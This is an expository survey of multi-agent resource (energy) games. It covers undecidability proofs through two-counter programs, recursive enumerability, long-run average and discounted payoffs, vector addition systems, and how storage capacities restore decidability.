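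A succeeding agent imposes a lower bound on a play, because its level must stay at zero or above. A failing agent imposes upper bounds, because until its level drops below zero, that level must stay below the agent's credit at every state. Otherwise, the agent could deviate and survive against all the others. Once the level drops below zero, the agent has failed for good and no longer constrains the play.

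Testing a counter for zero requires both kinds of bound. A shared level can have both, but with private stores one agent cannot provide both, because it cannot both succeed and fail. Brice therefore uses two agents for each counter, a tester that should succeed and a checker that should fail, and keeps their levels equal. A fifth agent, Witness, owns no state.

The game starts with two waiting states, one for each tester, where that tester can either move on or loop forever without using any resources. The token then follows the lines of a two-counter program. These are the edges for counter x, and those for y work the same way.

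| Edge | Who chooses it | Change in levels |
|---|---|---|
| a line that adds 1 to x | nobody, it is the only edge | +1 for x's tester and checker |
| a test of x, "not zero" branch | x's tester | −1 for x's tester and checker |
| a test of x, "zero" branch, to a state q′ | x's tester | none |
| q′ → next line | x's checker | none |
| q′ → exit | x's checker | −1 for x's checker |
| halt → halt | nobody, it is the only edge | −1 for Witness and both checkers |

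At the exit, the token loops forever for free. The game has an equilibrium in which Witness fails exactly when the program halts.

Suppose there is such an equilibrium. Only the loop at the halt state uses Witness's units, so the play reaches that state, and both checkers fail too. If the play handles some test wrongly, then until the first time this happens, the tester's and the checker's levels both equal the counter.

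- If the counter is zero and the tester takes the "not zero" branch, the tester's level drops to −1. It could have survived by staying in its waiting state, so the profile is not an equilibrium.
- If the counter is positive and the tester claims that it is zero, the checker has a unit to spend on the exit. It would survive there, so again the profile is not an equilibrium.

The play therefore follows the program correctly, and the program halts.

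Conversely, suppose the program halts. Both testers leave their waiting states and claim zero exactly when their level is zero, and the checkers never use the exit. The play reaches the halt state and Witness fails. The testers succeed, and Witness has no moves to change. A checker can reach the exit only from q′, where its level is zero, so leaving would take it to −1. Nobody gains by deviating. (The thesis has the testers claim zero when their level is positive, but the argument needs them to do so when it is zero.)

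In the four-line program from earlier, x's two agents build up 2 units each, use one unit on each of two visits to line 3, and reach q′ on the third visit with none left. The program halts with y = 2. In the final loop, Witness and x's checker fail in the first round, and y's checker fails in the third. If x's tester had claimed zero when x was 1, x's checker would have used its one unit on the exit and survived at level 0.

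The checkers fail when the program halts, but a checker can also fail in an equilibrium when the program runs forever, so Witness is needed too. Suppose x's checker is at q′ with nothing left, and the program will test x again while it is still zero. If x's tester threatens to take the "not zero" branch at that test, the checker will fail whether it stays or leaves, so it loses nothing by leaving and failing at once. Witness cannot fail this way because it fails only at the halt state.

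### Confirming that an equilibrium exists

An algorithm can still confirm every yes answer. The proof depends on Dickson's lemma. By this lemma, in any infinite sequence of lists of natural numbers, all of the same length, some list is followed later by one that is at least as large in every entry. This holds because every infinite sequence of natural numbers has an infinite subsequence that never decreases. We can pick an infinite subsequence of the lists in which the first entry never decreases, then an infinite subsequence of those in which the second entry never decreases either, and so on.

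In the sequence (3, 0), (2, 5), (1, 9), (0, 100), no pair is at least as large as an earlier one in both entries. Only 114 pairs could extend the sequence and keep this property, namely those with first entry 0 and second entry below 100, first entry 1 and second below 9, or first entry 2 and second below 5. A sequence with this property can be long, but it must be finite.

In any equilibrium of a game with private stores, some state recurs infinitely often after the last failing agent has run out. By Dickson's lemma, there are two visits to this state such that every surviving agent has at least as much at the later visit as at the earlier one. The agents can repeat the play between these visits forever. Each repetition starts with at least as much in every surviving agent's store as the one before, so nobody else runs out and the payoffs stay the same.

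The punishments also need only finite memory, as in games without a resource. The other agents can use a positional strategy to stop a deviator from surviving, though this may empty their own stores, which a Nash equilibrium allows. Brice's construction uses two memory states for each step of the finite path and the repeated stretch.

An algorithm can check a finite-memory profile in polynomial time. For each failing agent, it fixes the other agents' strategies and builds a graph whose states combine an arena state with a memory state. The agent can gain by deviating if this graph contains a path to a cycle with no net loss of resources, and the agent can follow the path and the cycle without running out. The algorithm checks the finite-memory profiles one by one until it finds an equilibrium with the required successes and failures. If there is none, it runs forever. It cannot stop at a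 computable maximum memory size, because such a maximum would make the problem decidable, and the problem is undecidable.

The problem is therefore recursively enumerable, unlike the problem with two shared resources and Büchi goals, where agent 2 might have to keep checking the counters forever. With private stores, each failure happens at a definite step, and after the last failure only lower bounds remain.

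### Subgame-perfect equilibria with two agents

Finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which allows no empty threats, is undecidable with private stores even for two agents. Brice's proof encodes a program with two counters, x and y, using agent 1's resource level for x and agent 2's for y. Agent 1 succeeds in every equilibrium because it can wait at the start forever, and the program halts exactly when agent 2 fails in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

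Agent 1 picks the branch at every test. If it claims that x is positive, it must consume a unit, and it fails if it has none. If it claims that y is zero, agent 2 can reach a safe end state by consuming a unit of its own, which is possible only if the claim is false. The other two claims need more elaborate checks.

- **Agent 1 claims that x is zero.** Agent 2 can object by moving the token to a state where agent 1 chooses between a safe end state, which costs agent 1 one unit, and a state that drains both agents. If agent 1 still has a unit, it pays and both survive, so the objection succeeds. If it has none, it fails either way, so it can drain both, and agent 2 gains nothing by objecting.
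- **Agent 1 claims that y is positive.** If agent 2 objects, agent 1 chooses between draining both agents and letting agent 2 decide. Agent 2 can then move to safety for free, or spend a unit to reach a state that drains only agent 1. If y is zero, agent 2 cannot afford to spend the unit, so agent 1 lets it decide and both survive. If y is positive, agent 2 can spend the unit and survive. Agent 1 expects this, so it drains both.

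The threats in these checks are credible because an agent who drains the other would do no better by acting otherwise. Nash equilibria do not require credible threats. Agent 1 could falsely claim that x is zero and threaten to drain both agents if agent 2 objects, even though agent 1 has a unit left and could survive. Agent 2 would then have no reason to object, and the check would fail to expose the false claim.

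It is decidable whether a two-agent game has a Nash equilibrium in which agent 1 succeeds and agent 2 fails. This result is not in the thesis, but a proof sketch follows. Only the failing agent's resource level has upper bounds, so finding a suitable play means searching a vector addition system that can test only one counter for zero. Klaus Reinhardt proved that reachability is decidable for such systems. The same question for subgame-perfect equilibria is undecidable.

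### A punishment that requires counting

Brice shows with a three-agent game that finite memory is not enough for subgame-perfect equilibria. Agent 1 owns states a and d, agent 2 owns b, and agent 3 owns c. From a, agent 1 sends the token to b or c. The agent there can either return it to a or pass it on to d. Each round trip from a gives every agent one unit. When the token reaches d, agent 1 has one unit more than the others. Each loop at d takes one unit from every agent, and agent 1 can leave at any time for an end state where levels no longer change.

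This game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which agents 2 and 3 both fail. Agent 1 sends the token to c, and agent 3 passes it to d. Agent 3 gains nothing by returning it, because agent 1 would then send it to b, where agent 2 would pass it to d for the same reason. At d, agent 1 loops until its store is empty, which takes the other agents' stores to −1, and then leaves.

If agents 2 and 3 return the token 1,000 times, agent 1 has to loop exactly 1,001 times at d, because the others survive if it loops fewer times and agent 1 itself runs out if it loops more. A strategy with a fixed number of memory states cannot count arbitrarily high, so after enough round trips it either leaves too early or loops forever. In a Nash equilibrium, agent 1 could threaten to loop forever.

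Brice's method of listing finite-memory profiles therefore cannot find every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The strategies in this example still have a short description, since agent 1 only needs a counter, so some other list might work. Brice leaves open whether any algorithm can confirm every yes answer. No algorithm can confirm every no answer, because that would mean recognizing all programs that run forever. (The thesis's introduction mentions enumerability for subgame-perfect equilibria, but its theorem covers only Nash equilibria.)

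### Long-run averages

The undecidability results depend on the exact resource level mattering at every step, and other ways of measuring a resource give different answers. The following table covers the problem of deciding whether an equilibrium exists in which every agent's payoff lies in a given range.

| What each agent cares about | Nash equilibria | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
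| its level never falls below zero | undecidable, yes answers can be confirmed | undecidable, unknown whether yes answers can be confirmed |
| its long-run average per step | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| its discounted sum | no answers can be confirmed, decidability open | no answers can be confirmed, decidability open |

With long-run averages, an agent's payoff is the limit of its average gain per step, or the lowest value the average keeps returning to if there is no limit. A two-step cycle that uses five units and then produces six has an average of ½, even though an agent who starts it with an empty store falls to −5. Under this measure, Brice's solar-powered hydrogen plant can stop at night or for cleaning and still have a good payoff, and a long unproductive start doesn't lower the payoff if the plant produces well later.

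No finite part of a play affects its long-run average, so agents cannot use the average to record a count. An algorithm only has to compute how often a play should repeat each cycle, using linear inequalities. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete if agents don't randomize and undecidable if they do. Brice proved the same NP-completeness result for subgame-perfect equilibria.

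Equilibrium problems with average payoffs can remain decidable even when agents also have goals in temporal logic. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) considers agents who first want to satisfy an LTL formula and, among plays that are equal in this respect, prefer a higher average payoff. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete if the agents use finite memory and ignore gains in the average smaller than a fixed margin.

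The method translates the formulas into parity goals in the standard way and leaves the averages unchanged. Including averages therefore does not raise the complexity class above that of LTL synthesis. But requiring a resource level never to fall below zero makes the problem undecidable, even without any other goals.

### Discounted sums

A discounted sum gives less weight to later gains. For a factor λ between 0 and 1, the payoff from gains d₀, d₁, d₂, … is d₀ + λd₁ + λ²d₂ + …. This suits agents who prefer income now to income in the distant future.

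After n steps, the rest of the play can change the payoff by at most λⁿ·M/(1 − λ), where M is the largest gain or loss on any edge. With λ = ½ and M = 10, the first ten steps determine the payoff to within about 0.02. So if a profile is not an equilibrium, finitely many steps are enough to detect a profitable deviation, and the same is true of payoffs outside the required range.

Brice's algorithm builds a tree of partial strategy profiles, which specify the agents' moves after more and more histories, and cuts off a branch as soon as one of these faults appears. If no suitable equilibrium exists, every branch ends. Since the tree has finitely many branches at each point, it is then finite by Kőnig's lemma, so the algorithm finishes and answers no. If a suitable equilibrium exists, the algorithm runs forever. For energy games, by contrast, an algorithm can finish and answer yes when a suitable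 equilibrium exists, but it runs forever when none does.

Deciding both answers for discounted sums would also solve the target discounted-sum problem, which *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) traces to Jean-François Raskin. The problem is to decide, for rational numbers a, b, λ and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t with discount factor λ. Brice turns it into a game where agent 1 chooses a or b at every step and always gets 0, while agent 2 receives the chosen numbers. Agent 1 never gains by deviating, so every profile is an equilibrium, and some equilibrium gives agent 2 exactly t when such a sequence exists.

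A small example shows why the problem is hard. Let the two numbers be 0 and 1, with λ = 2/5 and t = ½. A sequence that starts with 0 has a sum of at most 2/3, and one that starts with 1 has a sum of at least 1, so no sequence can reach a target strictly between 2/3 and 1. For t = ½, the first term must be 0, which leaves a new target of ½ ÷ 2/5 = 5/4 for the remaining terms. The next term must then be 1, which leaves a target of (5/4 − 1) ÷ 2/5 = 5/8. Repeating this step gives a twelfth new target of 6445/8192, or about 0.79, which is between 2/3 and 1, so no sequence works.

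The denominators double at each step, so no target ever comes up twice. If the targets never fell into the gap, this procedure would run forever without confirming that a sequence exists. With λ = 1/3, each step multiplies by 3, so the denominators cannot grow. The targets must then either become impossible or repeat, and the procedure can stop in either case.

*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (September 2026) solves a version in which the sequence is random, but the original problem was still open when the paper appeared.

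## Why equilibria are harder than contests between two opponents

With two shared resources, no algorithm can decide whether careful agents have an equilibrium that serves the controller. Yet an algorithm can decide who wins a contest between two opponents with any number of resources, even though one side must succeed against everything the other might do. The contest is easier to decide because a larger stock can only help the side that needs it, whereas in an equilibrium a larger stock can also help an agent who has to fail.

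### A contest over several resources

Brázdil, Jančar and Kučera (2010), in *Reachability Games on Extended Vector Addition Systems with States*, describe a workshop that uses up sticks, screws and wires to make several kinds of puppet. The manager decides when to order supplies and wants to always have at least one puppet of each kind on the shelf, while customers buy what they like. In such a game, one agent needs the resources and wins if no level ever falls too low. Resource levels never restrict the opponent's moves at its own states.

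Here is a small game with two resources, fuel and water. The opponent owns state o, where it uses up one unit of either fuel or water. The token then moves to state a, where the agent trades one unit of either resource for two units of the other, and the token returns to o.

Each round leaves the total unchanged, because the opponent removes one unit and the trade adds one. With a total of four and at least one unit of each resource, the agent can survive forever by always trading away the resource it has more of. Each entry below gives the levels at a and then after the return to o, with fuel first.

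| Levels at o | If the opponent uses fuel | If the opponent uses water |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 1), then (1, 3) | (3, 0), then (2, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 2), then (3, 1) | (2, 1), then (1, 3) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 3), then (2, 2) | (1, 2), then (3, 1) |

The agent loses from (1, 2). The opponent uses a unit of water, which leaves (1, 1). Either trade then empties a store, and the opponent takes that store below zero in the next round.

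### A surplus can be ignored

Suppose the agent starts from (5, 2) instead of (2, 2). It can ignore the three extra units of fuel and play as it would from (2, 2). Its fuel level is then always three units higher than it would have been, and the opponent has the same moves as before. A strategy that works from some stock therefore works from any larger one, a property called monotonicity.

Because of monotonicity, the minimal winning stocks determine all the others. In the example, the minimal stocks are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the agent wins from a pair exactly when the pair is at least as large as one of these in both entries. By Dickson's lemma, there are always finitely many minimal stocks.

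Monotonicity also gives a simple way to test a single stock. An algorithm explores every way the game can continue and stops a branch in two cases:

- A level falls below zero, so the agent has lost.
- The token returns to a state with at least as much of every resource as on an earlier visit in the same branch. The agent has then won, because it can repeat whatever it did since that visit.

Dickson's lemma guarantees that every branch stops. Each state has finitely many moves, so the tree is finite, and the algorithm can find the winner by working backwards from the ends of the branches. The trading rule ends every branch from (2, 2) within three rounds.

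To find the minimal vectors themselves, an algorithm must be able to tell whether the agent can win when the levels of some resources are fixed and the agent can have as much as it likes of the others. Rüdiger Valk and Matthias Jantzen proved in 1985 that an algorithm that can always answer this can also list the minimal vectors. In the example, no amount of water is enough without fuel. With one unit of fuel, some amount of water is enough, and trying 0, 1, 2 and 3 shows that the least is 3. With two units of fuel the least is 2, and with three it is 1. No amount of fuel is enough without water, so the list is complete.

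The question is easiest when the starting stock is not fixed. Brázdil and colleagues showed that if the opponent wins from every starting stock, it can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state, not on the resource levels. There are finitely many such strategies, so an algorithm can try them all.

### How hard the contests are

A strategy that ignores the levels is also a short proof that no starting stock is enough. Deciding whether some stock is enough is therefore in coNP, and Chatterjee, Doyen, Henzinger and Raskin proved in 2010 that it is coNP-complete. The following table shows the complexities that *Infinite-state games with energy objectives beyond counters* (Sağlam and Zetzsche, 2026) lists for costs in unary.

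| Question | Fixed number of resources | Any number of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Is some starting stock enough? | PTIME-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this particular stock enough? | PTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The bounds for a particular stock took several years to reach. The 2010 algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues first finds a stock large enough for every state from which the agent can win at all. It then tries smaller levels of one resource at a time, then two together, and so on. Each stage can need an exponentially larger bound than the one before, so with k resources the running time is a tower of k − 1 exponentials. Brázdil and colleagues suspected that a polynomial algorithm exists for every fixed number of resources, and *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* later proved this.

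Parity goals complicate the simple tree algorithm, because repeating a stretch of play might repeat a bad parity number. In *Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors*, Abdulla, Mayr and colleagues (2013) showed how to compute the minimal vectors for contests in which the agent must meet a parity goal and keep every level at zero or above. Their method fixes the levels of progressively more resources, and each step uses the answers found with fewer levels fixed. The proof that it stops relies on Dickson's lemma, so it does not bound the running time by any fixed tower of exponentials.

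### Vector addition systems

These results belong to the theory of vector addition systems with states, which are finite graphs with non-negative counters and no zero tests. An edge that would make a counter negative is unavailable. These systems are a standard model of concurrent processes that compete for resources.

For a single agent choosing a route, this is the same as the energy condition, because a sensible agent would never take a move that makes it fail. How hard it is to find a route depends on whether the agent needs enough of each resource or an exact amount. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop (2019), in *Long-Run Average Behavior of Vector Addition Systems with States*, summarize the results:

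- Deciding whether the system can reach a given state, with any counter values, is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. It lies between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME.
- Deciding whether it can reach a given state with exact counter values is decidable, but the running time exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials.

Even one exact test at the end makes the problem far harder. If the system can use exact tests any number of times, it becomes a two-counter machine.

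### When an empty store stops both sides

With two opponents, the energy condition and the rules of a vector addition system are no longer equivalent. Under the energy condition, the opponent may take any edge, and the agent loses if this takes a resource level below zero. In a vector addition system, the opponent can't take an edge that would make a level negative, so its choices also depend on the resource levels.

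This destroys monotonicity. Suppose the opponent owns a state where it can either stay forever or use one unit to move to a state where the agent loses. If the store is empty, the opponent has to stay and the agent wins, but if the store holds one unit, the opponent leaves and the agent loses.

Abdulla and colleagues call a game single-sided if only the agent's moves change the counters. They showed that single-sided games are equivalent to energy games. To turn an energy game into a single-sided one, the opponent announces its move and the agent has to carry it out. If the agent doesn't have enough of some resource, it must go to a losing state instead.

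A game is two-sided if both sides can change the counters, and two counters are enough to make such a game undecidable. Brázdil and colleagues give a short proof based on two-counter programs. One side, the simulator, runs the program and tries to reach the halting line, while the other, the checker, tries to stop it. At each test of x, the simulator has two options.

- **It claims that x is positive.** This move subtracts 1 from x, so the rules block it if x is zero.
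- **It claims that x is zero.** The checker can accept the claim, or use one unit of x to move the token to a trap, where it stays forever. If the claim is true, there is no unit to use, so the rules block the move to the trap.

The simulator can therefore force the token to the halting line if and only if the program halts. In the equilibrium proof for two shared resources, agent 2's exits serve the same purpose as the checker's trap. Agent 2 is always allowed to take these exits, but a careful agent gains nothing from an exit that takes a resource level below zero.

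If an empty store did not stop the checker, the checker could go to the trap after a true claim too, and the simulator would lose even if it played honestly. So an ordinary energy game can't encode the program in this way.

Deciding the winner is much harder if the game can continue after a counter reaches zero. If the agent loses as soon as any counter reaches zero, an empty counter never blocks a move, and Brázdil and colleagues showed that the winner can be decided for any number of counters. If the agent loses only by reaching zero at certain states, play can continue with empty counters, and the problem is undecidable with two counters. Even with one counter, the first version can be solved in polynomial time, while the second is PSPACE-complete.

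### When each side has its own store

Opponents may also have separate stores, like two robots that each run on a battery. *Energy Games with Resource-Bounded Environments* (Kupferman and Shamash Halevy, 2022) studies games in which the agent wins if it never runs out of energy or if the opponent runs out first. If both run out on the same move, the side that made the move loses.

In one of their examples, the opponent starts at a state where it can loop any number of times, and each loop gives each side one unit. It then passes the token to the agent, which can also loop, but each of its loops takes one unit from each side. When the agent leaves, the opponent loses one more unit, and from then on the agent loses one unit at every step.

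If the opponent looped 1,000 times, the agent must also loop exactly 1,000 times. Both stores are then empty, and leaving takes the opponent below zero. If the agent leaves earlier, the opponent survives and the agent runs out. If the agent loops a 1,001st time, its own move takes both sides below zero, and it loses. No strategy with finite memory can match every possible number of loops.

When the agent receives the token, it wins exactly if its resource level is at least as high as the opponent's. It still needs some minimum level against each opponent level, but there are now infinitely many of these minimums (0 against 0, 1 against 1, and so on). Dickson's lemma no longer gives a finite list because a higher opponent level hurts the agent.

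Kupferman and Shamash Halevy proved that determining the winner is decidable if each side has one resource, even though the game then has two unlimited resource levels, as many as a two-counter machine has counters. The problem becomes undecidable once either side has two resources.

Their undecidability proof keeps the sum of the two counters in the opponent's store, which makes a zero test possible. Suppose the agent's stores hold x and y, and the opponent's store holds x + y. If the agent claims that x is zero, the opponent can challenge the claim by repeatedly using one unit of y and one unit of its own. If x is positive, y runs out first and the agent loses. If x is zero, both run out together on the opponent's move, so the opponent loses.

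### Why equilibria need exact amounts

An equilibrium problem also contains contests between two opponents, since each agent that deviates faces the punishing coalition alone. These contests are monotone, so an algorithm can compute their minimal vectors. But in an equilibrium these vectors act as upper limits, because the play has to stay below the minimal vectors of every agent who fails. The energy condition still sets lower limits, and together the two can leave only one possible amount.

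Finding a route in a vector addition system is decidable, and so is solving the contests that determine the upper limits. The problem becomes undecidable only when the route has to stay within those limits at every step.

Decidability also depends on how often the agents can enforce an upper limit. If agent 2 can leave only at the final state f in the game that simulates a two-counter program, the problem becomes whether a vector addition system can reach a state with all its counters at zero, which is decidable.

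### The recipe for undecidability

The proofs for careful agents with shared resources need three ingredients: two unbounded counters, a test that each counter is high enough, and a test that each counter is low enough. The following table shows what happens when one ingredient is missing.

| Missing ingredient | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| second counter | careful agents with one shared resource | PSPACE-complete for parity goals |
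| unlimited levels | stores with fixed capacities | decidable, since there are finitely many combinations of state and level |
| test that a counter is low enough | careless agents | decidable with any number of resources |
| test that a counter is high enough | nobody minds if a store is empty | same as with no resource, so NP-complete for parity goals |

In the last case, neither test applies. A lack of resources can prevent an agent from deviating only if running out counts as failure. If it doesn't count as failure for any agent, every deviation is possible and the resource has no effect.

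The recipe also fits the games in which each agent has its own store, where Brice gets the two tests from two different agents.

The recipe applies to the search for a single route, and contests with an opponent need a slightly different recipe. In the games of Kupferman and Shamash Halevy, three stores are enough for undecidability, even though each side only has to avoid running out. The opponent's challenge replaces the missing test by comparing one store with another.

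### Testing the recipe on careless agents

If the recipe is right, careless agents should be easy to handle even when they share many resources, since they give no way to test whether a counter is low enough. The cooperative problem is decidable for them with any number of resources, though this is an inference, because Condurache and colleagues do not treat the case in their 2022 paper. As with one resource, the algorithm only needs to find a play that satisfies the temporal-logic formula for equilibria and keeps every resource level at zero or above. Abdulla and colleagues note that checking vector addition systems is decidable for many linear-time logics, which describe one run at a time.

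They also note that checking becomes undecidable for even very restricted branching-time logics, which can describe what else could have happened at each point of a run. An equilibrium is a branching condition because it concerns the deviations that agents could have made. With careless agents, the algorithm can answer all the branching questions in advance on the finite arena, but with careful agents the answers depend on the resource levels.

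Even when agents are careless, the cooperative problem is harder with many resources than with one. If the controller owns every state and wants to reach a target, the problem is to decide whether a vector addition system can reach a given state. The cooperative problem is therefore EXPSPACE-hard when the number of resources is part of the input, even for reachability goals. Peter Habermehl showed in 1997 that exponential memory is enough to check LTL formulas on these systems, so for parity goals the problem should be EXPSPACE-complete. With one resource and careless agents, it is only NP-complete.

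### Resources that do not simply add up

*Galois Energy Games* (Lemke and Bisping, 2025) extends the method of minimal vectors to moves that do more than add or subtract. In its example, a researcher has to bring a coauthor ten shots of espresso, and the number of cups limits how many shots he can carry. The direct way back from the coffee machine takes two units of time. The way past the department head's office is shorter, but she either delays him by one unit of time or takes one of the filled cups, and he can't control which.

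There are six minimal budgets:

| Cups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of time | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With one cup, he must take the direct way ten times, because he would have no cup left if the head took his. With four cups, three units of time are not enough. If he takes the direct way first, he uses two units and may need two more for the remaining six shots. If he goes past the office and loses a cup, he has seven shots left to deliver with three cups, which can take four units.

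Lemke and Bisping's algorithm works backwards from the goal. Having more resources before a move must never leave the agent with less after it, and for every amount the agent might need after a move, there must be a least amount that it needs before. For example, to have three shots after filling one more cup, the researcher needs at least two shots and three cups beforehand. When the agent chooses the move, it needs enough for only one of the options, but when the opponent chooses, it needs enough for all of them. The algorithm keeps only the minimal budgets and stops when they no longer change.

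For games with ordinary numbers, the running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and exponential in the number of resources. The main decidability proof has been checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, assuming that one side always has a winning strategy that depends only on the state and the resource levels. The method covers limits on one resource that depend on another, and multiplication by a fixed number. It doesn't cover moves that require an exact amount, because having more could make such a move impossible. It also excludes games in which both sides can run out of resources.

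### Stores that are not counters

Sağlam and Zetzsche extend the energy condition to other kinds of storage, such as a stack, where a program can add (push) or remove (pop) items only at the top. In their viability games, both sides may attempt any instruction, but the agent loses if either side attempts an illegal one, such as popping the wrong item. Ordinary energy games are the special case in which the storage consists of counters and the illegal instruction is subtracting from an empty one.

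The problem of deciding the winner has been classified for every type of storage in a broad family that includes stacks, counters and many combinations of them. Depending on the type, the problem is complete for PTIME, coNP, exponential time or 2EXPTIME, or it is undecidable.

One of the decidable types is a stack whose items each carry several integer counters that may go negative. The program can change only the top item's counters, and it can pop that item only when they are all zero. If neither side can execute an illegal instruction, as in a two-sided game, then with two counters per item it is undecidable whether the agent can keep the game going forever. The winner can be computed in exponential time if an illegal instruction instead makes the agent lose.

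This case shows that requiring exact amounts does not always lead to undecidability. In one of Sağlam and Zetzsche's examples, the agent wins only if the counters of the top item start at exactly (0, −1). Having more does not help, so monotonicity can't be why these games are decidable. A likely reason is that the exact test applies to all the counters of an item at once and removes the item, so a program can't test one counter and then continue with the other. Determining the winner becomes undecidable again if just one of the two counters must also stay at zero or above.

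## Storage limits and other restrictions that make the problem decidable again

The undecidability proof for two shared resources treats the resource levels as counters that can grow without limit. Batteries, water tanks and warehouses fill up, so Condurache and colleagues also studied a version in which every resource has a capacity. In that version, the cooperative problem for careful agents is decidable with any number of resources.

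### Unfolding the arena

When an edge produces more than the store can hold, the store loses the excess. An edge that changes the level by c takes it from x to min(x + c, B), where B is the capacity. Under the energy condition, a play still fails if any level drops below zero.

The order of the moves now matters. Suppose the capacity is 3 and the level is 2. Producing two units and then using two leaves 1, because one of the produced units exceeds the capacity and is lost. Using two units first and then producing two leaves 2.

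Capacities leave only finitely many combinations of state and resource levels, so an algorithm can build an arena, called the unfolding, that has one state for each combination. In the state (s, x, y), the token is at s with levels x and y, and the agent who owns s chooses the next move. Each edge from s to t becomes an edge from (s, x, y) to the state for t with the new levels. If a level would drop below zero, the edge leads instead to a failure state ⊥, which the token never leaves. The new edges need no costs, because the states already record the levels. The unfolding is therefore a game without resources and can be solved with the methods for such games.

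In an arena with ten states and two resources of capacity 100, each resource has 101 possible levels, from 0 to 100. The unfolding therefore has 10 × 101 × 101 + 1 = 102,011 states, including ⊥. A third resource of the same capacity raises the number to 10,303,011.

The agents' goals also need a small change, because the paper adds the requirement "never reach ⊥" only to the goal of the whole system. Suppose an agent wants to visit a state t whose only exit uses a unit that the store doesn't have. In the unfolding, the token can visit t and then fall into ⊥. This play meets the goal "eventually t", so the agent would deviate to it, although a careful agent counts the play as a failure. Replacing each careful agent's goal φᵢ with φᵢ ∧ ¬◇⊥ fixes this and matches the paper's definition of a solution, which ignores deviations that empty a store.

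Careless agents can continue toward their goals after a store is empty, so they need different treatment. An algorithm can compute their winning sets on the original arena, as before, and use the unfolding only to search for the play.

### Why the unfolding does not raise the complexity

The unfolding can be exponentially larger than the description of the game, because capacities are written in binary and each additional resource multiplies the number of states. With temporal logic goals, however, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as plain reactive synthesis.

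The reason is that long formulas increase the running time far more than large arenas do. As in the non-cooperative problem, translating the formulas gives up to about 2ᵐ parity numbers, where m is polynomial in the formulas' length, and the running time is roughly the number of states raised to the power 2ᵐ. An unfolding with 2ᵖ states contributes a factor of (2ᵖ)^(2ᵐ) = 2^(p·2ᵐ), which is still only doubly exponential. The lower bound again comes from plain synthesis.

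For simpler goals, however, the problem is harder with bounded storage than without resources. The paper doesn't treat Büchi and parity goals separately, but running the known algorithms on the unfolding solves them in exponential time. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with one resource, because the reduction from bounded one-counter automata never uses a resource level above the automaton's bound. Without resources, the problem with Büchi goals can be solved in polynomial time.

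### The game with two resources again

The three-agent game that opened the undecidability section has no solution when storage is unlimited. The controller has to loop at a at least three times to collect enough of the second resource, and by then there is enough of the first for agent 3 to leave for E23. Condurache and colleagues show that the same game has a solution if both capacities are 3.

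| Move | Change | Levels with unlimited storage | Levels with capacities (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first loop at a | (+2, +1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| second loop at a | (+2, +1) | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| third loop at a | (+2, +1) | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |
| a → b | (0, −1) | (6, 2) | (3, 2) |
| b → c | (−2, −1) | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| c → E12 | (−1, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| c → E23 instead | (−3, 0) | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |

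With capacities, agent 3 has one unit of the first resource at c and needs three. Looping there would give it more, but each loop uses two units of the second resource, and only one is left. Agent 3 therefore cannot reach its goal. Agents 1 and 2 both succeed at E12, so the profile is an equilibrium.

The paper gives the levels at c as (1, 2). They should be (1, 1), because the move from b to c uses a unit of the second resource and only two are left at b. The conclusion is the same either way, because even from (1, 2) agent 3 could loop only once without taking the level below zero.

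Extra loops at a do not ruin the equilibrium here, because the levels stay at (3, 3). In the earlier game with one resource, a surplus unit ruined the equilibrium because no agent could discard it, whereas a full store discards any surplus automatically.

One can work out from the edge costs exactly which capacities give this game a solution.

| Capacity of the first resource | Does a solution exist? | Reason |
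|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | no | the move from b to c uses two units |
| 2 | yes, if the second capacity is at least 5 | agent 3 can never hold the three units it needs |
| 3 or 4 | yes, if the second capacity is at least 3 | after three loops at a, agent 3 arrives with too little |
| 5 or more | no | agent 3 arrives with at least three units |

In the second row, the agents arrive at c with none of the first resource, so agent 3 must loop once before moving to E12. It has no reason not to, since it fails whatever it does.

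Enlarging the first store from 4 to 5 removes every solution, so an engineer who wants the system to reach E12 should install a smaller store.

In a contest between two opponents, a larger store never hurts the agent who needs the resource. *Energy mu-Calculus* (2020) finds a capacity for such contests beyond which there are no additional winning states. For equilibria, no algorithm can compute a capacity that always gives the same answer as unlimited storage, since such an algorithm would make the unlimited problem decidable.

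A solution to a game with unlimited storage remains a solution when storage capacities apply, provided its resource levels never exceed them. The capacities don't change the play, and they never leave a deviating agent with more of any resource than it would have had without them.

### What other restrictions take away

Every restriction below makes the counters in the undecidability proof too weak to simulate a program, but they do so in different ways.

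| Restriction | What the proof loses | Status for equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| surplus is lost | unlimited counters | decidable, with a published proof |
| overflow counts as failure | unlimited counters | decidable by the same unfolding |
| resources are only consumed | unlimited counters | decidable by the same unfolding |
| agents refill to any level they like | counters that remember a count | decidable by the sketch below; published results cover two opponents |
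| the number of steps is fixed | unlimited counters | decidable by a similar unfolding |
| the memory of strategies is fixed | runs of unlimited length | decidable, since there are finitely many profiles to check |

### Stores that must not overflow

A store may not be able to discard surplus safely. For example, too much pressure in a tank wears out its valve. Hélouët, Markey and Raha (2022) distinguish a condition that sets only a lower bound on the level from one that requires the level to stay within an interval at every step.

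For equilibria, the only change the unfolding needs is to send every edge that would overflow a store to ⊥. But this can greatly change the set of equilibria. In the game with two resources, the controller must still loop three times at a, so the first store must have room for six units. Agent 3 then arrives at c with four units and leaves for E23. If overflow counts as failure, this game has no solution for any choice of capacities.

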